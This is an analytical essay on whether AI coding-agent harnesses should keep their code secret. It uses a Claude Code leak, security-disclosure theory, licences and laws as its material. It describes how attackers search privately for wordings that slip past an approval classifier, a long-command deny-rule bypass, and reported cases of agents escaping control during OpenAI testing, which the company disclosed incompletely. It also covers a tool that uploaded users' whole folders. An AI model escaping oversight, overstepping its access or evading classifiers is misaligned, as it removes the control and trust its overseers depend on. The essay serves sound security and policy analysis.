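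The equality also holds only in the long run. A leak immediately makes attackers λ times more efficient but doesn't change the testing already done. In the example, the average time to a successful attack would drop from 10,000 hours to 2,000 until the defenders caught up. A sudden leak is therefore worse than publishing the code from the start, so harm that follows a leak is weak evidence against planned openness.

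### Swire's pit and camera

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft, law professor and former White House privacy official Peter Swire tries to explain why soldiers value secrecy and computer experts distrust it. He compares a pit covered with leaves to a hidden camera. The pit may catch the first intruder, but others learn to walk around it. The camera can keep working because intruders don't discover it by being filmed. He argues that the value of secrecy depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt and whether they tell one another.

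All three conditions weaken secrecy as a protection for software that anyone can install. Someone who wants to plant hostile instructions on a web page can run the same harness, try hundreds of versions in private and publish only the one that works, so the victim never sees the failed attempts.

Swire's 2004 article also considers how disclosure affects defenders. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he concludes that secrecy suits a military organisation, which can identify its own side and order everyone to adopt a better defence. He considers disclosure more useful when defenders are numerous and independent and nobody can warn them without also warning attackers. Harness users mostly fit the second description, though automatic updates give a developer some of the military's ability to change everyone's defences at once.

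The model has limits. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praises the model but notes that it ranks its factors as high or low without numbers. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected the comparison with physical security because people notice a stolen chair but may not notice that they have been hacked. For the same reason, a developer can keep relying on a hidden defence long after attackers have learned how it works.

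### How secret was the client code?

Claude Code's source was only partly secret before the leak, because anyone could inspect the installed program and its prompts. Outsiders later found the hidden marker the same way.

Anderson's λ helps describe how much hiding code achieves. It is 1 for someone with the readable source, somewhat higher for compressed JavaScript, and higher again for the compiled program that Anthropic has shipped since April. It is highest for code that stays on the developer's servers, which outsiders can study only by sending requests and observing the results. Hiding code that runs on the user's machine delays outsiders, and the length of the delay depends on how much work the code takes to understand.

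AI tools reduce that work. They can explain unfamiliar code, suggest names for functions whose names the compiler removed, and read far more of a program than a person would have the patience to read. The best evidence from this case is that people quickly rewrote Claude Code with AI agents, which suggests that the program's size was little obstacle. But they had the readable source and were copying its behaviour, which is easier than finding flaws in a compiled program, so their speed doesn't show how much AI has lowered λ.

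If AI helped attackers and defenders equally in finding flaws, Anderson's model would predict no change in the long-run balance between them. The short run would still be more dangerous, because an attacker can compare an old version with a repaired one, work out what the developer fixed and attack people who have not updated. Faster analysis gives those people less time to update. A closed developer keeps one advantage, because its own tools can read the original names and comments in the code, but this protects users only if the developer uses those tools before attackers find the same flaws.

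### Applying the arguments to a harness

Whether hiding harness code protects users depends on the component, so a developer can publish some parts and keep others private. The table applies Swire's two questions to the main parts of a harness.

| Part | Would disclosure help attackers? | Would it help defenders? | What can reasonably stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Greatly | No | All of them |
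| Permission logic and sandbox | Little, if they are sound | Greatly | Unrepaired flaws, for a limited time |
| System prompt | Little, because users can already record it | Somewhat | Names of unreleased products |
| Approval classifier | Somewhat | Somewhat | The model's internals and some test attacks |
| Abuse detection | Greatly | Little | The exact signals, but not the fact of monitoring |
| Decoy tools | Greatly | Little | The current list of decoys |

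Credentials are the clearest case because they are keys in Kerckhoffs's sense, which their owner can cancel and replace. A developer should never put its own credentials in a program that customers install, because every customer would then have a copy. Anthropic says the leak contained none. If it had, the company could have replaced them within hours, but redesigning its permission system would have taken longer.

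Permission logic and sandboxes should work even against an attacker who knows how they work. A sandbox that blocks access to a folder doesn't become weaker when an attacker reads its code, unless the code contains a mistake. Melissa Bischoping, of the security company Tanium, told SecurityWeek that the leak gave "meaningful insight" into how Claude Code enforces permissions but was not a foolproof roadmap for attacks. That insight is useful mainly where the enforcement has flaws. The limit on long commands was one such flaw, and it was hard to keep secret because anyone with a copy of Claude Code could have found it by trying longer commands.

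OpenAI publishes the equivalent parts of Codex, so a major developer evidently considers publication workable. Nobody has compared how often attackers succeed against Codex and against closed harnesses, so its example doesn't show that openness made it safer. A company that uses Codex can still keep its own settings private. For example, it might hide the list of internet addresses its agents may contact, because an attacker might be able to send stolen files to one of those addresses. Keeping the list private adds a little protection, but the company should still choose addresses that would be safe if the list became public.

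### Classifiers

An approval classifier is a harder case because it has no single flaw that a developer can fix. It will always approve some harmful actions. An attacker who has its full instructions, or the model itself, can test thousands of wordings in private and keep the ones that pass, and blocking one wording leaves many others. This is the best argument for secrecy in any part of the harness that evaluates individual actions. Kerckhoffs's rule does not fully answer it, because a classifier has no small key that could be kept secret while everything else is public.

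An attacker with an ordinary account can continue the search even when the classifier is hidden, because Claude Code notifies the user when auto mode refuses a command and the attacker can learn from each refusal. A secret prompt makes the search slower and less certain. Running the classifier on the developer's servers may achieve more, since the developer can limit repeated attempts, notice an account that makes unusually many, and change the classifier without telling anyone. Swire recommends this kind of change and compares it to moving the pits each night so that an old map no longer works.

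Keeping a classifier secret also hurts defenders, because users who don't know what it should block and how often it fails will trust it with decisions it handles badly. Outside researchers measured the error rates of Claude Code's classifier without needing the model's internals. A developer can therefore publish error rates and the default lists of what the classifier blocks and allows, while withholding the model and some of the test attacks. Anthropic already publishes these lists. Withholding some attacks also makes the measured error rates more reliable, because a classifier trained on published attacks can score well on them and still miss new ones.

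### Abuse detection and decoys

Abuse detection resembles Swire's camera. A reseller learns nothing when a developer flags its account, and can only guess at the signal once the developer acts on it. A developer that bans accounts as soon as it detects them helps resellers quickly learn what it detects. Waiting and banning many accounts at once reveals less, but the abuse continues in the meantime. Swire describes the same problem for the Allies in the Second World War, who had broken the German Enigma cipher but could not use every message without revealing that they had.

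A hidden detection method also has to be somewhere its targets cannot inspect it. Anthropic's hidden marker was in a program on users' own machines. Detection on a server avoids this problem and requires no hidden changes to users' software. Swire adds that openness about surveillance may be justified for reasons other than security, such as accountability. A developer can tell users that it looks for resellers, what data it collects and what happens to flagged accounts, without listing the signals it uses to detect them.

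Measures against distillation, such as decoy tools, mostly protect the developer. Swire (2005), in *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely independent. A company may have a good commercial reason to hide its decoy tools, but that is not evidence that hiding them makes users safer, nor a reason to hide the permission code in the same program.

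Decoys may also work less well against a large operation. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of them trapped. The traps deter someone with one copy of the program but not someone with many, who can lose a few and still have others. A copier with thousands of accounts could compare the tools that each account receives and discard any that never do anything. Since the leaked code only requested decoys from Anthropic's servers, the company could change them regularly. A copier would then gain less from knowing that decoys existed than from knowing which ones were in use that day.

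### What followed the leak

The leak looks like a natural experiment because it suddenly made a closed program readable to outsiders. Adversa AI reported the deny-rule failure within days, and Anthropic appears to have fixed it soon after, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak* (2026). Anthropic also repaired several other deny-rule weaknesses that month. Public scrutiny may have hastened those repairs, but the changelog does not record what prompted them.

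Criminals moved faster than the researchers. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that the criminals were offering fake copies of the leaked code on GitHub within 24 hours. The downloads contained Vidar, a program that steals passwords and other data, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. One of these GitHub pages appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026).

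This harm came from the publicity, because the criminals' downloads would have worked as bait even if nobody had posted the real code. Trend Micro thinks the same group had probably been running the campaign since February, using the names of more than 25 products. Claude Code was the name people were searching for that week. Trend Micro found 104 GitHub repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two distributed malware. It did not report how many people installed the malware.

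An official release might have reduced this danger, because people who wanted the code would have had a safe place to get it. It would not have ended the campaign, because the group also used the name of OpenClaw, whose source anyone can download from its developers.

Harm from the code's content is harder to see. Trend Micro, which sells security products for AI agents, lists longer-term risks such as easier discovery of vulnerabilities and better-designed prompt injections. Bischoping warned that criminals could use the code to build convincing imitations of Claude Code that steal data. These risks are credible, but neither source documents an attack that depended on the leaked code. Such an attack could have happened without anyone tracing it to the leak, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

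The leak's benefits are just as uncertain, because nobody knows what outsiders would have found without it. Check Point had already found three faults in how Claude Code handled project settings. Anthropic had also fixed a fault, in version 2.1.74, that let users' own rules override an administrator's instruction to ask first. Without the leak, someone might have found the limit on long commands a month later, or an attacker might have found it first.

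Claude Code is also unusually famous. A similar leak from a less famous program would attract fewer volunteer readers but might still attract criminals, so it could do more harm and less good. Anderson suggests that a better comparison would be to follow a program that has split into open and closed versions and measure how each improves. Google's replacement of Gemini CLI with a closed successor could allow a similar comparison if the two products share enough code.

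### The case for delay

The case for secrecy is strongest when the secrecy is temporary. Anderson's proof assumes that developers fix flaws as soon as someone finds them, but they don't. He cites a study that found IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also have good reasons to delay updates, since a new version can break something they depend on. During those delays, attackers can use a public description of a flaw before most users benefit from it.

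Anderson also reports a further-reaching argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that if a program has a very large number of unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes it safer, while announcing it makes every unpatched copy easy to attack. Anderson illustrates how this could happen with a system that has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one flaw and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and has only a one in 1,000 chance of having found the attacker's. If access to the source code made everyone's search five times faster, the attacker would need about 200 hours and the defender's chance would rise to only one in 200.

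Bank security hardware is an example of publicity leading to more attacks. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs had been in use for about 20 years, with little attention from outsiders, when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and Anderson writes that the technology became largely ineffective. The weaknesses had existed throughout, and banks had built a great deal on the assumption that they did not, although a defender of secrecy can point to the two decades of apparent protection.

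This argument is especially strong for harnesses because they change so quickly. Most flaws are in recently added code, and Anderson notes that access to the source makes it easier to see which code is new. If Anthropic published Claude Code's source as soon as it released each version, attackers could focus on the latest changes before anyone outside the company had tested them.

Some attackers also learn more slowly than others. Swire's interviews with network security experts suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers follow written instructions and fail when a step doesn't work. He concluded that it can be right to withhold news of a flaw until a repair is ready. The delay may be shorter now that an AI tool can explain the failed step, but withholding the instructions still slows attackers somewhat. Adversa AI published its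 account of the deny-rule failure before it could tell readers which version might be safe. It could have warned users that long commands were risky and withheld the details until Anthropic confirmed a fix.

These arguments justify waiting until a flaw is repaired, but a delay with no end date removes the pressure to repair it. Anderson has seen vendors stay quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act, and one company spent its entire grace period arguing over which department was to blame. Users' reports that Claude Code was saving passwords went unresolved for almost 15 months. A fixed notice period gives the developer time to repair the flaw and a reason to finish before the period ends. If attackers are already using the flaw, the delay protects users less, and an early warning without technical details may be better than silence.

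A developer could apply the same delay to the source itself. At April's rate of about one release a day, publishing Claude Code's source a month late would leave outsiders reading a version about 30 releases old. Most users would have moved to a newer version, though many of the unrepaired flaws would presumably still be in it. Outsiders would see hidden functions late, but perhaps sooner than they do now. Complete source published on that schedule would have revealed the hidden marker in early May, almost two months before anyone reported it.

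A company could also show the current source only to selected reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. This gives attackers less information and still lets someone outside the company check the permission code. How well it works depends largely on who the reviewers are. Anderson found that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the competitors and research students who attack a product after its release. Private review also gives up one benefit that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted from an open design, because sceptical users would have to trust the reviewers instead of checking for themselves.

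## Should publishing harness code be expected or required?

None of the main US and EU laws on AI and software security requires developers to publish their harness code, so outsiders can read only what each company chooses to release. In 2026 xAI opened its coding harness after users caught it uploading their files, while Google moved its consumers from an open harness to a closed one. A duty to publish the whole harness would be hard to justify, because it would miss whatever runs on the developer's servers and might encourage developers to move more code there. There is a better case for expecting developers to publish the code that enforces permissions and isolation, along with a record of each change to it.

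### Licences in December 2026

| Harness | Licence | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Source code and its history |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Apache 2.0 | Source code since July 2026, perhaps not all of the current program |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Apache 2.0 | Source code, though consumers can no longer log in |
| Antigravity CLI (Google) | Closed | A change log and a short introduction, as of May 2026 |
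| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Closed, all rights reserved | Documentation, a change log and the sandbox runtime |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | Closed at its launch in 2025 | Documentation and the installed program |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone read, change and redistribute code, even in a commercial product, if they keep the required notices, but it does not oblige a developer to accept outside contributions. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Grok Build Goes Open Source* that xAI refuses them and has turned off public bug reports, taking security reports through HackerOne instead. Vaughan counts Grok Build as the second major command-line coding agent released in full, after Codex in April 2025, but this omits Gemini CLI, which was already public.

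xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened the code under pressure. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, recounts that running the program in a folder could upload the entire folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user who ran it in their home directory reported losing control of their SSH keys, password database, documents and photos in this way. xAI turned the feature off, promised to delete the files and published about 845,000 lines of code. Willison presumed that the company wanted to regain its users' trust.

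The release let Willison check part of xAI's account. Some of the upload code was still there, but the function that had saved a session's state now only returned an error. The code doesn't show whether xAI had deleted the files it already held. xAI said that deleting the files, opening the harness and no longer retaining data by default together offered "complete user privacy". That claim is too strong for anyone who uses xAI's models, because the harness still has to send those models the user's code. The claim is closer to the truth for people who run Grok Build with a model on their own computer, which xAI also allows.

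The published code may already no longer reflect the product. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which bought the coding company Cursor in August, has renamed Cursor's editor Grok Build and now runs the terminal tool on Cursor's harness. Anyone relying on Willison's July findings would first have to confirm that the public repository contains the new harness.

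### Google's move to Antigravity CLI

Google released Gemini CLI in June 2025. By the following May it had over 100,000 GitHub stars, 6,000 merged changes and hundreds of contributors, according to *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026), the post in which Google announced the tool's replacement. Users had 30 days' notice before Gemini CLI stopped working on 18 June 2026 for people with free accounts and for subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans. Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts* confirms that they can no longer log in and directs them to the Antigravity products.

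Businesses with Standard or Enterprise licences and anyone paying for an API key kept their access. Google said it made the change to focus on one product suited to several agents working together. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) objects that this reason would make more sense if Google were not keeping the old tool for paying customers. Google may have had contracts to honour, but it could have unified its products without making the new one closed-source.

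Vigliarolo (2026), in *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI*, found only a change log, a readme file and an animated image in Antigravity CLI's public repository. Some developers accused Google of using their contributions to improve a closed product. The Apache 2.0 license permits this. Without Antigravity CLI's source code, nobody outside Google can tell how much of Gemini CLI's code it contains.

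Dmitry Lyalin, who led the Gemini CLI product, replied that the old repository would keep its licence and continue to receive bug and security fixes for business customers. Its code therefore remains useful to researchers. But the open licence covers only the program, not the model service behind it. Most consumer accounts no longer work with the open harness, and the source of its replacement is not public.

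Google also describes Antigravity as having a "server-side harness". If Google published the command-line program tomorrow, outsiders would still not see that part.

### What each option lets outsiders check

| Option | What an outsider can check | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller documentation | Whether the stated limits suit the user's needs | Whether the program enforces them |
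| Published prompts and change logs | What the developer tells the model, and when that changed | Whether the record is complete |
| Customer audit logs | What an agent did in one organisation | Activity that the log does not capture |
| Confidential outside audit | Potentially everything, but only for the auditor | The auditor's skill, independence and freedom to publish |
| Open safety components | How rules and isolation work | Whether the product uses those components everywhere |
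| Open source with matching builds | The whole program on the user's machine | Servers, models and remotely controlled settings |

Fuller documentation is the least demanding option, and Simon Willison has argued for it. He has complained that developers rarely document sandboxes thoroughly, and that without details "it's hard to know how much I can trust them". When Anthropic published its overview of how it contains Claude, he called the overview fantastic. It names the isolation technology in each product and describes risks the company had missed.

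Documentation also makes other checks possible, because an outsider can't show that a deny rule failed unless the developer has said what the rule should do. But better documentation would have exposed the limit on long commands only if Anthropic's writers had known about the limit and recognised that it mattered.

Published prompts and change logs also show how a harness has changed over time. The kind of release note Thereallo wanted would have let users judge Claude Code's hidden marker when it appeared instead of three months later. The log would also need to include changes made on servers, such as turning a protection on for more users, because these can alter a harness without a new release. Most developers already keep such records internally, so the main difficulty is deciding what to publish and accepting the complaints that follow.

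Customer audit logs help an organisation see what its own agents did. In August, Anthropic began letting security teams retrieve transcripts of Claude Code sessions through its Compliance API. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) calls this the clearest view yet but points out that it misses local hooks, local configuration and activity by other companies' models. The article calls for more monitoring and relies heavily on Token Security, which sells tools for finding and governing agents and so could profit from that advice. Its general point is still sound, because a transcript can show that an agent opened a database but not whether it should have had access.

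Token Security also paid for a survey of 418 people who work in IT or security. Of these, 68% thought they had a good view of the AI agents in use, but 82% had come across an agent they hadn't known about within the past year. At least half of the respondents must therefore have been confident despite such a discovery. Audit logs can also contain employees' messages, private code and passwords, so a company that collects more of them has more to protect.

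A confidential audit can reveal what the other options miss. An auditor with enough access could read server code, see which users have a protection turned on, and compare internal test results with public claims. METR's investigators had this kind of access, within limits, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

When an audit is private, the public has to trust the auditor, who may want to be hired again or may depend on the company's cooperation. A useful audit report would therefore list the versions examined, the tests run, the questions left open and any limits on what the auditor could publish. An audit also goes out of date quickly when a developer releases new versions several times a week, unless the auditor reviews the code again or can monitor changes.

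Anthropic has argued for open safety components and released its sandbox runtime so that others could audit it. It has not published the code that splits a command into pieces, compares those pieces with the user's rules, and decides whether the command runs inside the sandbox. Outsiders found the clearest mismatch between stated and implemented safeguards in that code. Publishing it would let anyone test unusual cases without the rest of Claude Code. Anthropic would also have to show that the shipped program uses the published code on every path that leads to a decision about a command, because several of its April fixes were for paths on which a deny rule did not apply.

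### Matching a program to its source

Fully open code lets outsiders examine the most, but only if the installed program was built from that code. So that outsiders can check this, the developer publishes the exact revision, the compiler version and the build settings. An outsider then repeats the build and compares the hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the hash of the official program. If the hashes match, the files are the same. For the hashes to match, the developer has to remove build dates and machine-specific details, and the outsider has to exclude the digital signature, which only the developer can produce.

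SpaceXAI's Grok Build repository includes a file that identifies the matching revision in the company's internal code. This helps researchers say which version a finding concerns. It does not prove that the official download was built from the public code, because outsiders cannot see the internal repository. Users can avoid this problem by compiling and running the published code themselves, but few customers will do that for every update.

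Even a perfect match would not cover what the developer's servers send, such as the verdicts on actions in Claude Code's auto mode or the current prompts for Codex. Full publication therefore settles most questions about deny rules and sandboxes, fewer about approval classifiers, and almost none about what a company does with the data it receives.

### What publication costs developers

The most obvious drawback of publishing harness code is that competitors can copy it. Willison found that Grok Build contains tools ported from Codex and OpenCode, with notices that appear to comply with their licences. OpenAI gave a competitor tested code for free by publishing Codex.

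Keeping code closed does not prevent imitation, though. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex can import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings, and that OpenHands reads Claude Code's plugin format. Competitors could build these features because Claude Code's behavior and file formats were visible to them. Keeping code closed mainly protects details that users cannot observe.

Some of those details are in the safety code. The smallest harness in the same study has about 100 lines, and its reported scores on a programming benchmark are in the same range as those of far larger systems, although the scores come from different models and dates. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the production systems differ from it mainly in areas such as safety, error recovery and cost control. If so, a good permission system is part of what a company sells, and asking the company to publish it has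 a commercial cost. That cost seems smaller for basic rule checking, which several open harnesses already do well, than for an approval classifier that took months of private testing.

Publication also ends trade secret protection for whatever it reveals. US federal law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it allows others to learn a secret by reverse engineering. A developer that ships a program to customers has already accepted some risk that they will learn its secrets this way. The developer has a stronger claim to secrecy for code on its own servers, where abuse detection also works best.

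Developers can publish harness code without supporting volunteers. Google accepted thousands of changes to Gemini CLI and faced resentment when it moved on from the project, while xAI publishes code but accepts no outside changes. xAI's approach gives researchers most of what they need to check safeguards, but they have to report ordinary faults some other way.

A legal requirement could even reduce what outsiders can see. If the law covered only code installed on users' machines, a developer could comply by moving its permission logic to a server, where outsiders could no longer inspect it. A requirement that also covered servers would expose abuse detection unless regulators wrote exceptions, which companies might stretch. These problems are reasons against a general duty to publish. They apply much less when a customer or government agency makes published permission code a condition of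 buying a harness, because the buyer can refuse a product that hides the relevant code.

### What the law already requires

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for AI models, for software security or for honest selling, and a harness falls partly under each.

| Law | Does it reach the harness? | Must statements be true? | What must the developer disclose? | When does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
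| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Indirectly, through the model | Yes, to the regulator | Mainly reports to the regulator | Model duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Only when it talks to people or generates content | No general rule | That an AI is involved | August 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes, to authorities | Exploited flaws to authorities; repaired flaws to the public | Reporting since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |
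| California's SB 53 | Rarely | Yes, about catastrophic risk | A safety framework and model reports | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Rarely | Yes, on the matters it covers | A safety framework and incident reports | January 2027 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Yes | Yes | No general duty, though an omission can deceive | Already in force |

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are closer to a confidential audit than to a publication requirement. Its code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for these models. The code's safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, asks developers to test each model with software and tools like those it will have in use, so a harness can affect the results. Developers also send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including its system prompt. The public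 is entitled to much less, usually a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, for an evaluation, and can fine a developer that supplies misleading information.

Article 50 requires developers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. It contains no rules on permissions or sandboxes. It may not cover Claude Code's undercover mode, which hid AI involvement from the maintainers of public projects. A maintainer who reads a proposed change is not necessarily interacting with an AI system, and the article does not specify whether program code counts as text.

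The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the harness most extensively. It covers software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, and the developer's remote services that the software needs to perform any of its functions. A coding harness that customers install fits that description well. Since 11 September 2026, developers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

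Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Developers will have to ship products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, based on an assessment of the product's risks. After releasing a security update, they will have to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected versions, though they may wait until users have had a chance to update. If this duty had applied in April, Anthropic would probably have had to announce its repair of the limit on long commands, for which no advisory appears to exist. The rule on defaults might also lead authorities to ask why a sandbox is off by default. The Act does not require public source code, but authorities can demand internal design documents when they need them to check compliance.

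California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about compliance with the framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. It might cover a false claim that a sandbox could contain a highly dangerous model, but it would not cover a deny rule that fails to protect someone's files. Companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

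New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It is no more likely than SB 53 to expose an ordinary fault in a permission rule.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices, is much older and broader. Under the commission's policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. The commission's 2020 allegations against the video-call company Zoom resemble two of the mismatches found in Claude Code. The commission said Zoom had promised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could unlock meetings, and had secretly installed a program that bypassed a protection in Apple's browser. Zoom settled and agreed to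 regular outside assessments of its security.

A developer that claimed deny rules always take precedence while knowing of an exception could face the same kind of challenge. The hidden marker would be a harder case, because most customers never triggered it and a regulator would have to show that not disclosing it mattered to those who did. Section 5 also applies only after the fact, and a regulator can't act until someone discovers the mismatch.

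### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The complaint calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI allegedly knew its environment was flawed, broke its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack. The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. No court has ruled on these allegations.

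OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California's suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to stronger safeguards it had introduced since July.

In its complaint, California accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models but objects that the company removes or omits them during training and experiments. A ruling for California would therefore prove little about Codex's sandbox. It could still make developers more careful about describing any sandbox as secure, because the same state law covers statements about products.

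The complaint also shows that a government may learn little without a strong right to information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about no more than a third of them. Bonta says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of attorneys general had demanded more openness before the suit.

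California is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. A thousand proven violations by both OpenAI entities would cost $5 million, which is small for a company of that size, so the court orders could matter more. A win could also encourage developers to say less about their safeguards, because laws against false statements pose little risk to a developer that says nothing. The AI Agent Index found that many developers already say nothing. These laws work better when another law or a large customer also requires the developer to describe certain protections.

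### Takedowns and safety research

US copyright law lets a company ask a host such as GitHub to remove infringing copies, and Anthropic did this with the leaked Claude Code source. If the host removes a copy, the person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the host must usually restore the copy within about two weeks unless the company sues. Because copyright does not cover a program's design, a researcher can still describe a faulty deny rule without reproducing the code.

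The takedowns did not stop research. Adversa AI published its findings days after the leak, and Barbaste and colleagues were still using a circulated copy in July. But these researchers had to accept some legal uncertainty, because courts decide case by case whether keeping a private copy for study is fair use, a copyright exception for purposes such as criticism and research. Universities may not want to take that risk.

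Barbaste and colleagues describe one study that did not use the exposed code. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* compares thirteen open-source coding agents and excludes Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. Research on harnesses can therefore leave out one of the most widely used products. The exclusion isn't evidence that takedowns deterred Rombaut, since the study would have needed official source anyway.

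Takedowns also protect users to some extent. Criminals used fake copies of the source to spread malware, and removing repositories that offered "leaked" code would have taken some of those copies down. Anthropic also has a legitimate interest in stopping others from redistributing its program. Neither purpose requires action against someone who studies a copy privately and publishes only findings. Anthropic could promise not to pursue such researchers while continuing to remove public copies. This would do it little harm now that so many people have read the code.
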